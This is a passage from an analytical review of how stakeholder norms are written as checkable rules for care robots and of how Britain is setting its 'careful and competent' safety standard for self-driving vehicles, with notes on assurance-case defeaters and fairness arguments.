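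The study is still useful because the tool took less than a minute per system to find faults that the participants had missed when they reviewed and agreed the rules by hand. Of the 68 faults in the table, 38 were insufficiencies and 20 were conflicts that occurred only in particular situations. Each of these conflicts depended on only two or three of the 20 to 33 measures in the rules, so a reader could easily miss it. The small sample matters little here, because one good example is enough to show that a tool can find something people overlooked.

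The earlier paper leaves it uncertain whether other people would get the same benefit. Its participants were co-authors who had not developed the method, and they also judged whether each fault was genuine. No residents or patients took part, and the study had no comparison group working without the tool.

Kolyakov and colleagues then improved the tool's explanations, mainly by hiding irrelevant measures, and tested the new version with a philosopher, a software engineer, a psychologist and a doctor. Each of them fixed one conflict and one insufficiency with the old version, and one of each with the new version on different systems. These are the times for the conflicts, presumably in minutes:

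| Participant | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Psychologist | 6.27 | 2.49 |
| Software engineer | 3.51 | 2.42 |
| Philosopher | 3.39 | 2.36 |
| Doctor | 1.50 | 1.15 |

All four participants were faster with the new version, as they were for the insufficiencies. But this would happen by chance in 1 test out of 16 if each person were equally likely to be faster with either version. People also differed widely in speed. On the ALMI conflict, the doctor with the old version was faster than both participants who used the new one. The new version also completed code automatically, which saved time whether or not its explanations were clearer. The test measured speed, so it cannot show whether the repaired rules were better for people who live with the robot.

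*Normative Requirements Operationalization with Large Language Models* compares two sets of rules. A philosopher and a psychologist worked without guidance and wrote 19 rules for a phone app that monitors lung disease, with no conflicts or redundancies. A lawyer and a doctor worked systematically through a dementia-care robot's capabilities and wrote 57 rules, in which software later found 24 conflicts and 12 redundancies. The second set had more problems partly because it had more rules that could conflict. Its 57 rules form 1,596 pairs, which is too many to check comfortably by hand, while 19 rules form 171.

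The two teams then swapped systems and used both the systematic method and the checker. They ended with 26 and 28 rules and resolved every fault the checker found, but this took at least twice as long as the systematic method alone. Again, the participants were co-authors, and the teams differed in profession as well as method. The comparison suggests that anyone who encourages stakeholders to write more rules should also give them a way to check those rules, but two teams are too few to show how large the benefit is.

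### Using language models to find and repair faults

People often leave out what seems obvious to them when they write rules. For example, one rule might tell a robot to mute its notifications when its battery is low, while another tells it to send the user a warning. A person can see that these rules conflict, but a logic checker treats "mute notifications" and "send warning" as unrelated labels. The same paper used GPT-4 to suggest such unstated relationships and asked the stakeholders to accept or reject them.

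Across the nine systems, GPT-4 suggested 103 relationships, and a majority of the stakeholders accepted 53 of them. With these 53 added, the checker found 13 more faults, six of them conflicts. The method is therefore useful even when many suggestions are wrong, provided somebody reviews them. For a system that helps cars give way to emergency vehicles, the stakeholders rejected 19 of the 25 suggestions. GPT-4 is now an old model, so this error rate is probably a poor guide to current ones.

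Language models can also explain conflicts and propose repairs. A checker's output is a string of event names and clock ticks, which means little to most lawyers. *Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs* (Kleijwegt, Getir Yaman and Calinescu, 2025) describes a tool that turns this output into a short explanation and offers two possible fixes.

They tested it with two small groups of experts in law, ethics and psychology. Each group had 25 minutes to repair a set of rules with four deliberate faults. With the language model, both groups fixed all four, one of them in 12.5 minutes. Without it, each group fixed two before time ran out. Participants said the model's suggestions gave them more confidence, though some contained syntax errors.

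Both groups used the language model first, then worked without it on a different system. Tiredness could have slowed them in the second task, or practice could have helped them. A better test would have half the groups start without the model.

A repair passes this test if the checker no longer reports a fault, but the resulting rule may still be a bad one. For example, deleting the user's right to refuse would remove the conflict between the fall and the fire alarm. A model that suggests this may save the experts time, but they still have to notice what the user would lose. If the model's explanation makes one fix sound natural, they may accept it without asking the user. The tool could help by also listing who gains and who loses from each suggested repair.

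### Building the rules into the robot

In stage 4, engineers connect each event and measure to the robot's sensors, speech software and controls. They train the robot on labelled examples of obeying and breaking the rules, such as falls in which the user does or does not give assent. They also add software guards that detect events and block or require actions while the robot runs. Because the guards are separate from the rest of the software, engineers can change a rule without fully retraining the robot.

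Stage 5 verifies the design against the finished rules. In an example from Calinescu and colleagues, the engineers accidentally let the robot finish its current task before dealing with an emergency. The verification tool finds a sequence in which the user falls while the robot is fetching ingredients. The robot takes three minutes to abandon the task and two more to call, so it breaks the 4-minute limit even though the user assents.

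The tool finds this mistake before anybody gets hurt, but it checks only a model of the design. If the speech software interprets "no" as "yes", the robot can call against the user's wishes while the model still satisfies every rule. The engineers therefore also need evidence that `humanAssents` matches what users mean, including users with slurred speech.

*Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues, 2026) presents a working guard of this kind for a robot that helps patients with diabetes through exercise and meals. The guard reads the robot's sensors, determines which of nine rules apply, and sends the robot the required actions, which override its existing plans. Engineers can load new rules while the robot is running.

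The team tested the guard on 750 randomly generated situations, and it chose the expected action every time. It added an average delay of 76 milliseconds, which is negligible for a rule that allows two minutes. The time needed to evaluate the rules grew roughly with the square of the number of clauses, so doubling the clauses made evaluation take about four times as long. Evaluating a set as large as the biggest published one still took only about 15 milliseconds.

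These results show that the guard follows the rules, but not that the rules are right, because the expected actions came from the same rules. The situations were also simulated. The team demonstrated only one rule on a real humanoid robot, and the prototype did not yet handle time limits. It therefore could not have enforced ALMI's rules about falls and fires, which depend on time limits.

Four academics reviewed the nine rules. All worked in areas related to computer science and had published on SLEEC methods. They made useful corrections, such as adding a requirement to ask the patient before leaving the door open in a warm room. But none were patients, nurses or physiotherapists, who would be more likely to know whether encouraging a tired patient is kind or dangerous. De Sanctis and colleagues acknowledge that their rules may be incomplete.

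### Whether norms can be written as rules at all

Many people doubt that norms can be turned into rules a machine can be checked against. Calinescu and colleagues cite Alan Turing's remark that nobody can write rules for what a person should do in every conceivable circumstance. Ordinary norms also rely on judgement. Britain's Highway Code tells drivers to move back to the left after overtaking as soon as they can without cutting in, but the right distance depends on the speed, the weather and the other driver.

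One reply is that a robot needs far fewer rules than a person. ALMI's full set has 39 rules, which refer to 41 events and 15 measures. Even if each measure could only be true or false, there would be 32,768 combinations, which is too many for a committee to discuss, but software can search them. Troquard and colleagues add that the rules people produce by this method follow a simple pattern, so ordinary logic can represent them without the special logics philosophers have developed for norms.

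This addresses the concern about quantity, but a robot can still respond only to distinctions in its vocabulary. If it has no measure for fear, it must treat a frightened refusal like a calm one, and checking more combinations of its existing measures won't change that. Stakeholders have to notice that the distinction matters, and engineers have to find a way to detect it.

Even the simple pattern leaves room for dispute. *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (2026) argues that the usual logical reading of "unless" creates inconsistencies when rules have several exceptions, and proposes a different structure. An exercise rule from De Sanctis and colleagues shows why this matters. When the patient stops exercising, the robot shows the next exercise after a minute's rest, with these exceptions:

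- If the patient did too few repetitions, encourage her.
- If the robot has already encouraged her, ask her how she wants to continue.
- If the exercise has caused a physical problem, suspend the session and alert a nurse.

In De Sanctis and colleagues' logic, an exception counts only if all the exceptions before it also hold. A patient who finishes every repetition but hurts her shoulder would therefore see the next exercise. Under Calinescu and colleagues' definition, the last exception that holds takes priority, so the robot would alert the nurse. De Sanctis and colleagues chose their order to avoid needless interruptions, and expect other software to handle severe physical problems. But a nurse who read the rule in English would probably expect the robot to call her.

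Another reply to the objection is that the robot will behave in some way whether or not anybody writes a rule. If the team doesn't decide how long a refusal lasts, the duration will come from a programmer's default or from the robot's training. A written limit of "4 minutes" may be crude, but a user or her daughter can read it and object.

This is a good reason to write the rules, but it does not justify all that people claim for them. Calinescu and colleagues call their approach "the only way" to ensure that a machine acts as a moral person following the same norms would. None of the studies comes close to showing that, and a robot can obey all 39 rules and still treat somebody badly in a way nobody foresaw.

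Calinescu and colleagues acknowledge that values conflict, that stakeholders may never agree, and that nobody yet has a good test for when a set of rules is sufficient. They call for better methods of deliberation and formal criteria for when to stop. In the meantime, teams could show stakeholders both the rules and what the robot would do in particular cases. Most patients would object if they saw the robot respond to an injured shoulder by showing the next exercise, but few will spot that problem by reading a chain of exceptions.

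## Deciding how safe is safe enough: the British rules for self-driving vehicles

A safety standard for driverless cars affects everyone who uses the roads, including people who will never ride in one, whereas a rule about when a care robot may call an ambulance mostly affects one household. The British government is now setting such a standard for self-driving vehicles, and has repeatedly asked companies, road-safety groups and members of the public whether these vehicles should be as safe as a "careful and competent" human driver, or safer.

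### Three candidate standards

The Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, which advise on changing the law, reviewed the rules for self-driving vehicles from 2018 to January 2022. According to the Department for Transport's *Self-driving vehicles* (2024), they received 404 written responses and held 350 meetings. They asked about three possible standards:

- As safe as a competent and careful human driver.
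- As safe as a human driver who does not cause a fault accident, meaning a collision for which the driver is to blame.
- Overall, safer than the average human driver.

The second seems the strictest. A car could still meet it after hitting a child who ran out too late for anyone to stop, but not after one scrape that a better driver would have avoided. The third is the loosest, because the average includes drivers who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones.

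All the respondents agreed that the vehicles should be safer than human drivers in general, but their opinions were otherwise divided, according to the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), the consultation document for the current draft rules. The Commissions concluded that acceptable safety depends on how much risk the public will accept, and that no single or easy test can settle it. They thought the question was essentially political and should be answered by ministers. The consultation produced no standard, and it showed that the people most interested in the subject were unlikely to agree on one. This is a good reason to leave the choice to politicians, because voters can remove them.

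### How much safer than average

Ministers chose the first candidate, and the government has since maintained that a careful and competent driver is safer than the average driver. That is almost certainly true, but it does not specify how much safer.

Suppose that careful and competent drivers have one collision per unit of distance. Impaired or distracted drivers cover a share s of all miles and have k times as many collisions per mile. The average rate is then

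(1 − s) + sk = 1 + s(k − 1)

If impaired or distracted drivers cover a tenth of the miles and are five times as likely to crash per mile as careful and competent drivers, the average crash rate is 1.4 times that of a careful and competent driver, who therefore has about 29% fewer collisions than average. If they cover a twentieth of the miles and are three times as likely to crash, the average is 1.1 times the careful and competent rate, and the difference shrinks to about 9%. These numbers are invented, and estimating what the standard would achieve requires real ones.

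In the first example, nine-tenths of all driving is careful and competent, yet the careful and competent driver is much safer than average because a few bad drivers raise the average risk so much. So saying that most drivers already meet the standard does not contradict the government.

### The 2022 consultation

The department consulted the public on its choice for eight weeks from August 2022. The proposal stated that meeting the standard meant driving more safely than the average human driver. Officials classed 56% of the 66 relevant responses as positive, 39% as negative and 5% as neutral. The question was open-ended, so these figures depend on how officials read each answer.

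Among organisations, 73% were positive. The department gave no separate figure for individuals, but its percentages are consistent with positive responses from about 27 of 37 organisations and 10 of 29 individuals. If these counts are right, only about a third of the individuals supported the standard, and the overall majority depended on the organisations. The organisations included research and professional bodies, law firms, vehicle manufacturers and road-safety groups.

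Some opponents wanted a stricter standard, and others understood "competent and careful" to mean something less demanding than the government intended. None of them thought the standard was too strict. The department kept it, arguing that a higher standard could hold back the technology and lose the safety improvements it would bring, and that the public would not accept a lower one. It also left open raising the standard later.

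### The Automated Vehicles Act and the 2025 call for evidence

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 received Royal Assent on 20 May 2024, according to CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026), a law firm's briefing. Under the Act, the Secretary of State for Transport must prepare a Statement of Safety Principles for judging whether a vehicle can drive itself safely. The minister must frame the principles with a view to securing two results:

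- Authorised vehicles will be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers.
- Road safety in Great Britain will be better than it would have been without them.

A fleet could drive as safely as careful and competent drivers without making the roads safer overall. Suppose average drivers have 1.4 collisions for every one that a careful and competent driver has. If driverless taxis that meet the careful and competent standard replace average drivers mile for mile, collisions fall. But cheap taxis may also attract people who would have walked or caught a bus. Once the taxis drive more than 140 miles for every 100 they replace, there are more collisions than before. If the taxis replace only careful and competent drivers, there is no improvement even without the extra miles.

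The minister must consult organisations that represent the industry, road users and road safety, but has no duty to ask the public directly. Both Houses of Parliament must approve the statement before it takes effect. The Vehicle Certification Agency will consider the statement when authorising vehicles, and another regulator will consider it once the vehicles are in use, according to the Department for Transport's *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework*.

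The Act's wording, "equivalent to, or higher than", left open how safe is safe enough, so the Department for Transport asked about it again between June and September 2025. *Automated vehicles* (2026), the department's summary of the responses, counts 80 responses, 15 of them from individuals. The other 65 came from organisations, including eleven safety and road-user groups, nine insurers, and seven developers or manufacturers. The summary lists none of them as a disability group or an academic organisation.

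That absence matters because one of the 39 questions was about the effects on people with legally protected characteristics, such as age, race and disability. Respondents worried that a vehicle might fail to recognise a wheelchair user, a guide dog or somebody who moves unusually. Disabled people might have named other hazards.

The number of responses is also a poor guide to how many people each one represents. The Royal Society for the Prevention of Accidents, a charity, consulted its National Road Safety Committee and its working group on automated vehicles before it replied (RoSPA, 2025). Its reply counts as one response, the same as a letter from an individual.

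Respondents again disagreed about how high the standard should be. Some thought "careful and competent" was too low for a machine that never gets distracted, or meant accepting today's deaths and injuries. Others considered it realistic, and a few thought nobody could measure anything higher. Respondents agreed much more about fairness, with 85% of the 59 who answered wanting a principle on equality and fairness between road users.

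### The deliberative workshops

The department then commissioned deliberative research, in which people learn about an issue and discuss its trade-offs before giving their views. DG Cities, Reed Mobility and DJS Research held six workshops in three places, one for drivers and one for non-drivers in each. The Department for Transport's *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (2026) gives the attendance:

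| Place | Drivers | Non-drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Leicester (urban) | 15 | 14 |
| Stirling (semi-urban) | 15 | 14 |
| Acle and nearby villages in Norfolk (rural) | 15 | 11 |

The researchers chose the places for their contrasts. A third of Leicester's households have no car, while in Acle only 3% of employed residents take the bus to work. Rural non-drivers, who had the most to gain from a driverless taxi, were the hardest group to recruit, partly because the venue was in Norwich and the journey put them off.

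This exercise was small, with 84 people attending one session each. The government also commissioned Traverse's *CAV public acceptability dialogue*, for which more than 150 people each attended three workshops in late 2018, one of them lasting a full day.

Each session began with a discussion of road safety, followed by a video about automated vehicles and questions to an expert. The facilitators then introduced the benchmark. Participants sorted scenario cards in groups, worked through a journey to hospital, and sorted types of evidence by how much they would trust each. They also saw figures for people killed or seriously injured on the roads, and a graph that ran from dangerous driving through average driving to careful and competent driving. They filled in an online survey five to seven days before the workshop and another after it.

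Participants easily described good driving, mentioning anticipating hazards, leaving space for cyclists, staying calm and following the Highway Code. Several wanted to add "considerate" to "careful and competent". Participants rarely mentioned casualty rates unprompted. The figures on deaths and injuries mostly reinforced what people already believed. Those who thought most drivers were careful and competent found the numbers proportionate to the amount of driving, while those who did not found them high. However, a few rural non-drivers changed their minds and decided that most drivers were not careful and competent.

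Many participants complained that the phrase "careful and competent" was vague. A driver in Stirling said there were "15 different opinions about what it means" in a room of 15 people. One participant thought half of all drivers met the standard, while others thought it should mean the top 5%. Most drivers in all three places believed that most drivers were careful and competent, but no non-driver in Leicester did. People who walk, cycle and wait at bus stops see how others drive, so their view deserves at least as much weight as drivers' view of themselves.

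Participants agreed more about who should be in charge. Nobody suggested that companies should set the standard or assess themselves. When asked afterwards which evidence they would trust most, 35 of the 84 participants chose independent certification or audit, 16 chose real-world safety outcomes, and only 11 chose a comparison with a careful and competent driver. This suggests the careful and competent driver benchmark will not reassure many people unless somebody independent confirms a vehicle has met it.

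### Why support for the benchmark rose

Before the workshops, 38% of participants considered "careful and competent" a reasonable benchmark for automated vehicles, 45% were unsure and 17% said no. Afterwards 73% said yes, 17% were unsure and 11% said no. The share who agreed that the standard could apply to both humans and machines rose from 55% to 89%.

The researchers describe the support as moderate to positive, with reservations about clarity. They say their sample was not representative, so the 73% figure should not be read as the level of public support. There was also no comparison group, so the effect of discussion cannot be separated from that of the video, the expert or a wish to please the organisers.

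A more serious problem is that the participants may have approved a stricter standard than the one in the law. Their support increased once they understood the benchmark as well above average, and the researchers credit a picture that presented it as the "golden standard". They concluded that the criteria should make the benchmark equivalent to "only the standard of the very best drivers". But the government started from current law, which expects every human driver to be competent and careful, and a standard that applies to everyone can hardly be that of the very best.

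The invented figures above show how much the two readings can differ. A standard that nine-tenths of driving already meets may be 29% better than average, but it is not a golden standard. When participants judged a road incident, they nearly always thought a careful and competent driver would have avoided it. They had already learned that the benchmark was high, so their strictness may partly reflect how the facilitators had presented it.

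The department's own summary of the research is more careful. It accurately reports that people accepted the benchmark more readily when they understood it was a higher standard than average driving, but it omits how much higher they thought it was.

### The ten draft principles

The department published the research on 17 June 2026, the same day as its draft statement. In shortened form, the draft principles are that self-driving vehicles should:

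1. Follow traffic law and the Highway Code.
2. Stay under control at all times.
3. Predict, detect and respond to hazards.
4. Adapt to the road and the weather.
5. Behave predictably.
6. Improve road safety for all.
7. Interact safely with all road users, particularly those most at risk.
8. Interact safely with the emergency services.
9. Drive themselves only within the limits of their design.
10. Suit the territory where they will operate.

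The table compares the draft with what people had asked for.

| Request | Who made it | The draft's response |
|---|---|---|
| Describe safe driving as behaviour | Workshop participants and most 2025 respondents who defined it | Most of the principles do so |
| Protect every group of road users | 85% of those who answered in 2025 | Principles 6 and 7 |
| Set the bar above careful and competent | Several respondents in 2022, more in 2025, some participants | Equivalence, as a minimum |
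| Give concrete, measurable criteria | Participants and respondents in every round | No measurements or thresholds |
| Set a numerical target | One 2025 respondent and one participant | None |
| Cover cyber-security or explain the vehicle's decisions | Most of the 26% who opposed leaving these out | Neither, because the department prefers to handle them elsewhere |

The department gave practical reasons for refusing a numerical target. Before authorisation, a vehicle will have driven too few miles in Britain to produce a statistically meaningful result. Some police forces have also had problems recording collisions, which makes local comparisons unreliable. These are good reasons not to make a target a condition of authorisation, but weaker reasons not to use one later, in the annual report on the fleet's performance that the Act already requires.

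The choice of behaviours rests on the department's assumption that if vehicles behave like careful and competent drivers, they will collectively be as safe as those drivers, and the roads will become safer. This is plausible, but a machine can drive well for a long time and still have a rare, dangerous fault. Suppose a fault makes a car swerve once in 100,000 miles on average. An examiner who watches the car for 500 miles has about a 0.5% chance of seeing it swerve, while a fleet with this fault that covers a million miles a week would swerve about ten times a week. One respondent to the call for evidence said that automated vehicles vary less than humans and so might be consistently wrong in certain situations. Besides observed driving, the department expects simulation, track tests, a safety case and monitoring after release.

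The wording of Principle 1, which requires vehicles to comply with road markings, will also cause difficulty. Rural drivers in the workshops wanted a vehicle to cross markings when safety required it. Rural non-drivers wanted it to follow the Highway Code strictly, though they also allowed it to break the law to avoid an accident. This is the problem of the solid white line again, and the draft doesn't specify which principle takes priority when two conflict.

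Principle 6 is ambiguous about whether one group may become less safe. Its heading promises better safety "for all", and the consultation document says that improvement should not come at the expense of any group. But the explanation beneath the heading says only that vehicles should avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk" to a group. System A, the invented example above, cut total injuries by 60% but injured 17% more pedestrians. The heading would seem to rule it out, while the explanation might allow it if somebody decided that 17% was proportionate. Deleting "disproportionate" from the explanation would remove the ambiguity.

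### How much the participants influenced the draft

The department's text matches the public's views most closely on behaviour. The department says it drew five themes from the responses and the workshops: vehicle control, hazards, traffic rules, other road users and road conditions. It then wrote at least one principle for each, so readers can trace the principles back to what participants said, which is not possible with many consultations.

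But the department might well have written the same principles without them. In its 2022 proposal, it had already discussed holding vehicles to the same "standard of behaviour" as human drivers. The agencies that run driving tests and approve vehicles had also adapted the driving examiners' assessment framework for automated vehicles. Any experienced driving instructor would probably have listed the same five themes.

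The research questions also encouraged people to name behaviours, because two of them asked which "behaviours" characterise a careful driver and a competent one. The call for evidence provides slightly stronger support, because it asked more neutrally what "characterises" careful and competent driving, and many respondents still named behaviours. Participants did not reject statistics. Drivers in Leicester asked for "data, data, data", and people in several groups considered deaths and serious injuries an important measure.

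The fairness principle even more clearly predates the call for evidence. A year before the call opened, the Parliamentary Advisory Council for Transport Safety, a road-safety charity, reported that the government had already promised a principle on equality and fairness in notes published alongside the Bill (PACTS, 2024). The 85% who supported the principle in 2025 therefore did not originate it. They may have helped to keep it, since some respondents wanted to drop it, arguing that the international rules already covered fairness.

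Those who wanted a higher standard did not get it in either 2022 or 2026. This does not prove that the department ignored them, since it recorded their view, gave reasons for rejecting it, and asked the question again. But the standard has stayed at equivalence through every round since 2022, so there is no published evidence that participation changed it.

Participation does seem to have led the government to explain its standard more fully. Respondents in 2022 asked what a competent and careful driver was, and workshop participants asked again. The government now has ten principles where it previously had one sentence, although the Act required a statement of this kind anyway.

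### The case for a higher standard

People who want a higher standard argue that a machine with all-round vision and quick reactions should do better than a person, and that the public forgives human mistakes more readily than mechanical ones. In DG Cities' *Safety drives public support of automated vehicles*, the share of survey respondents willing to use an automated vehicle depended heavily on how safe it was compared with a competent and careful driver:

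| Safety of the vehicle | Willing to use it |
|---|---|
| Slightly less safe | 3.7% |
| As safe | 36.8% |
| Slightly safer | 56.5% |
| Much safer | About 75% |

On these figures, little more than a third of people would ride in a vehicle that exactly meets the draft standard. The survey measured willingness to ride, though, and pedestrians' willingness to share the road with one could differ. The choice was also hypothetical, and people's answers may change once they have seen driverless taxis in their own town. A non-driver in Leicester made this point about aeroplanes, saying people trust them because they have been around for so long.

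The survey seems to conflict with the workshops, where most people ended up accepting vehicles as safe as a competent and careful driver. The two groups may have understood "competent and careful" differently. If survey respondents took it to mean roughly average, then in asking for "slightly safer" they wanted something better than average, which is also what the workshop participants thought they were getting. Both groups may therefore want the same level of safety. DG Cities worked on both studies, so it would be well placed to test this by asking people to judge specific collision rates instead of phrases.

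The government also argues that nobody has defined a standard above careful and competent. That is true, but the government also says its call for evidence produced no clear definition of careful and competent. Participants suggested an advanced driving test or an experienced driving instructor as a higher benchmark. The Dutch vehicle authority already describes a careful and competent driver as someone good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners, which sounds considerably better than the ordinary motorist. A British examiner could assess a vehicle against that standard about as easily as against the present one.

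### The case for accepting equivalence, or less

The best argument against a higher standard is that more people would die because of the delay. In 2022, 1,711 people died on British roads. If driverless vehicles would prevent some of these deaths, those deaths would continue during every year spent proving that the vehicles are even safer.

Whether the wait is worthwhile depends on its length and on what happens afterwards. Suppose vehicles at the lower standard would prevent 10 deaths a year, starting now, while a stricter standard would prevent 15 a year but start two years later. After t years, the lower standard has prevented 10t deaths and the stricter one 15(t − 2). The totals are equal when

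10t = 15(t − 2), which gives t = 6

If vehicles admitted under the lower standard never improve, the stricter standard prevents more deaths over any period longer than six years. But if software updates after two years allow those vehicles to prevent 15 deaths a year, the total prevented under the lower standard stays 20 higher from then on.

But with a lower standard, a few terrible early crashes could turn the public against the technology and delay it by more than two years. Respondents who wanted a higher standard to protect public trust made roughly this argument. Neither side has good figures for the length of the delay or the chance of a backlash, so the claim that a higher standard would reduce safety is a forecast that the government has not supported with numbers.

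The same reasoning could justify a standard lower than "careful and competent". In the earlier example, where the average collision rate is 1.4, a vehicle with a rate of 1.2 would fail the British standard but prevent about 14% of collisions if it replaced average drivers. It would cause 20% more collisions if it replaced careful drivers, and regulators cannot easily control who gives up driving. The Law Commissions' third option would have allowed such a vehicle, but few people said they would ride in one, so its makers might have struggled to find passengers.

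Industry respondents pressed for international alignment in 2025. The new UN regulation also refers to a competent and careful human driver, so a stricter British test could mean extra work for companies that want to sell the same vehicle in several countries. This is a reasonable argument about cost, but it bears on safety only to the extent that the extra work delays vehicles that would prevent injuries. The UN wording is "at least equivalent", so it also permits a safer vehicle.

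Too much caution may also cause problems. One respondent warned that human drivers could become aggressive around vehicles that drive too timidly, and rural drivers in the workshops said much the same. A non-driver in Leicester thought machines deserved some of the leniency that people get, because nobody would ban all human drivers after one accident.

Starting at equivalence and raising the standard as the technology improves would address much of this. The department describes equivalence as a minimum, and the Act lets ministers revise the statement, but the draft sets no date or trigger for a review. Some workshop participants expected companies to let standards slip once they had won customers. A fixed review, perhaps every three years, would give those participants a commitment to hold the government to.

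### Since the consultation closed

The consultation closed on 9 September 2026, and the government does not appear to have published its response by early December. Some respondents have published theirs. The industry body ITS UK supports the draft in its *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026), but wants clear definitions, objective metrics and practical requirements for evidence. That is close to what the workshop participants wanted, although companies need to know what they must prove, while the public wants to know that somebody has checked.

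Outside the formal consultation, PACTS held a roundtable on the draft in July with people from government, industry, insurance, universities, local authorities and road-safety organisations. In September, King's College London announced a grant for research into public trust, and its *School for Government awarded grant to study public trust in automated vehicles* (2026) explains that policymakers still need robust evidence on public attitudes. The deliberative researchers had also recommended a larger, representative study to test the wording of the principles. That study would be most useful before Parliament votes on the principles.

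London's politicians have also asked who should decide whether the vehicles may operate in a particular city. The London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who’s driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026), published in October, discusses criteria for consenting to driverless passenger services, including road danger, congestion, accessibility, passenger safety and dealings with the emergency services. The transport writer Christian Wolmar, a long-standing sceptic about driverless cars, welcomed its call for more local democratic accountability. In *London is the big test for driverless cars*, Wolmar (2026) points out that central government, not the capital's transport authority, controls the timetable.

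A national vehicle standard cannot settle all of these local concerns. A car could satisfy all ten principles and still be unwelcome on a particular street when school lets out. Congestion depends on how many taxis a city already has, and the department deliberately left passenger safety to other parts of the rules.

Ministers must next lay a draft of the statement before Parliament. Readers can then compare that draft with the June one to look for any effect of the latest consultation, starting with the word "disproportionate" in Principle 6. The department expects the wider rules to be in place in the second half of 2027.

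## Challenging the safety argument before and after deployment

Even under a national standard, each company must argue that its own vehicle complies, and people outside the company may find flaws in that argument. Engineers call a reason to doubt an assurance case a defeater. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) distinguishes rebutting defeaters, which are reasons to think a claim is false, from undercutting defeaters, which are reasons to doubt a claim without showing that it is false. If a company claims that its taxis keep clear of emergency scenes, a photograph of one parked on a fire hose rebuts the claim, while learning that none of the company's test scenes contained a hose undercuts it, even if no taxi has ever touched one.

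Outsiders will usually find undercutting easier, because they don't have to wait for something to go wrong. An imaginary safety case for a driverless taxi gives them four things to dispute:

| Part of the case | What the company wrote | A possible challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The taxi keeps clear of emergency scenes | A fire crew photographed one on a hose |
| Assumption | Remote staff can move a stuck taxi quickly | A crew waited eight minutes |
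| Evidence | The taxi stopped for flashing lights in every test | No test had caution tape across the road |
| Context | City streets in normal use | Storms bring down trees and wires every winter |

A more ambitious challenger can build a countercase, an assurance case for the opposite of the top claim. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) recommends this as a remedy for confirmation bias, since the people who write a safety case are trying to support the system and tend to read the evidence in its favor.

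Challenges to a safety argument, known as defeaters, are easily lost. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) reviews 46 papers and finds that engineers record defeaters inconsistently and often leave out the reasoning. It proposes a standard card that covers who raised the challenge, what prompted it, when and where it applies, why it matters, how the team dealt with it, any remaining risk and what should trigger another review. Rejected challenges stay on file, because a later reviewer may learn as much from them as from the accepted ones.

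Gohar and colleagues tried the card on two case studies and left user studies for later. The card is based on 16 criteria, and a firefighter coming off a night shift is unlikely to meet them all. Someone on the company's side would have to expand the firefighter's short complaint into a full card, then ask the firefighter whether it still matches what they meant.

Outsiders also need to be able to understand the safety case. *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (2025), on automated vehicles, notes that the people who build a safety argument can follow it partly because of things they know but never wrote down. Outside reviewers lack that knowledge, which can also be an advantage. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports that even a limited independent review of an AI developer's safety case raised issues that affected what the case's conclusion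 meant. The reviewers were assessing the value of their own work, but the finding is plausible.

### An argument about who benefits and who bears the risk

Somebody might accept every injury figure in a safety case and still object that the danger falls on the wrong people. Porter, Habli and colleagues (2022), in *A Principles-based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems*, give that objection a place. Their top claim is that using the system will be ethically acceptable, which they define as meaning that affected people "could not reasonably reject" the decision to deploy it. The team supports the claim in four steps:

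1. List the benefits for each affected group, with evidence that they are real.
2. List the risks that remain for each group after the engineers have reduced them.
3. List the ways in which the system limits each group's control over their own lives.
4. Put the three lists side by side and ask whether the distribution is fair.

The fourth step first excludes cases where a group bears risk without any benefit, a group that gains very little gets no compensation, or anyone unduly loses control. The team then checks whether the system would entrench an existing inequality, for instance by being useless to disabled passengers. Specialists and the affected groups then discuss the remaining cases.

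Porter and colleagues illustrate the method with an imaginary robotaxi service from a city's railway station. Here is a short version, with the last row added:

| Group | Benefit | Remaining risk | Limit on control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passengers | Cheaper, easier travel | Crashes, loss of privacy | May be unable to stop or redirect the car |
| Pedestrians and residents | Cleaner air, perhaps safer streets | Collisions, being filmed | Cannot opt out |
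| Human taxi drivers | None, unless somebody provides it | Losing their work | No say in the service |
| Operator | Profit | Lawsuits, a damaged reputation | Very little |
| Fire crews and the people they are trying to reach | Fewer crashes, if the taxis are safer | Blocked streets, damaged hoses | Cannot move an empty car |

The taxi drivers fail the first exclusion, so the service needs to offer them something, such as retraining. The fire crews' benefit depends on a safety record that does not yet exist, and they have no control, so the operator should at least give them a way to move the car. Porter and colleagues do not include emergency crews in their example groups, although San Francisco's firefighters were filing reports about robotaxis that year. The method applies the right test to each listed group, but someone has to identify the groups first.

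The judges would be a multidisciplinary team and the affected groups, or representatives those groups trust. Porter and colleagues want the most vulnerable risk-bearers to be well represented, and an independent person, such as an ethicist, to be present so that the richest party does not dominate. They think a trustworthy regulator may consent on behalf of people who are impractical to ask individually, such as pedestrians.

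When groups disagree, an objection does not automatically block a plan. It is reasonable for a resident to object to bearing most of the risk for no benefit, but not for an operator to object only because it wants more profit. The parties suggest adjustments, such as publishing air-quality data or guaranteeing passengers' privacy, until everyone can endorse the result. If a forbidden combination of risk and benefit remains, the system should not go into use. But if reasonable people still disagree about the rest, the method cannot settle the disagreement. Somebody must also decide whose objections are reasonable. In practice this will probably be a regulator, which ought to publish its reasons.

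*Safe, Ethical and Sustainable* (McDermid, Burton and Porter, 2023) works through a disagreement of this kind in an imaginary city. The city wants to replace its 50 diesel buses with one of three driverless electric fleets: 500 small cars (A), 250 small cars and 25 buses (B), or 175 shared shuttles (C). People who travel alone do best with A and families with C. C scores best on most measures, but bus drivers would lose their jobs and lone travellers would have to share with strangers. The paper proposes retraining the drivers and adding some small cars to the shuttles. It also suggests recording each group's position, though no real groups took part and McDermid, Burton and Porter filled in the ratings themselves.

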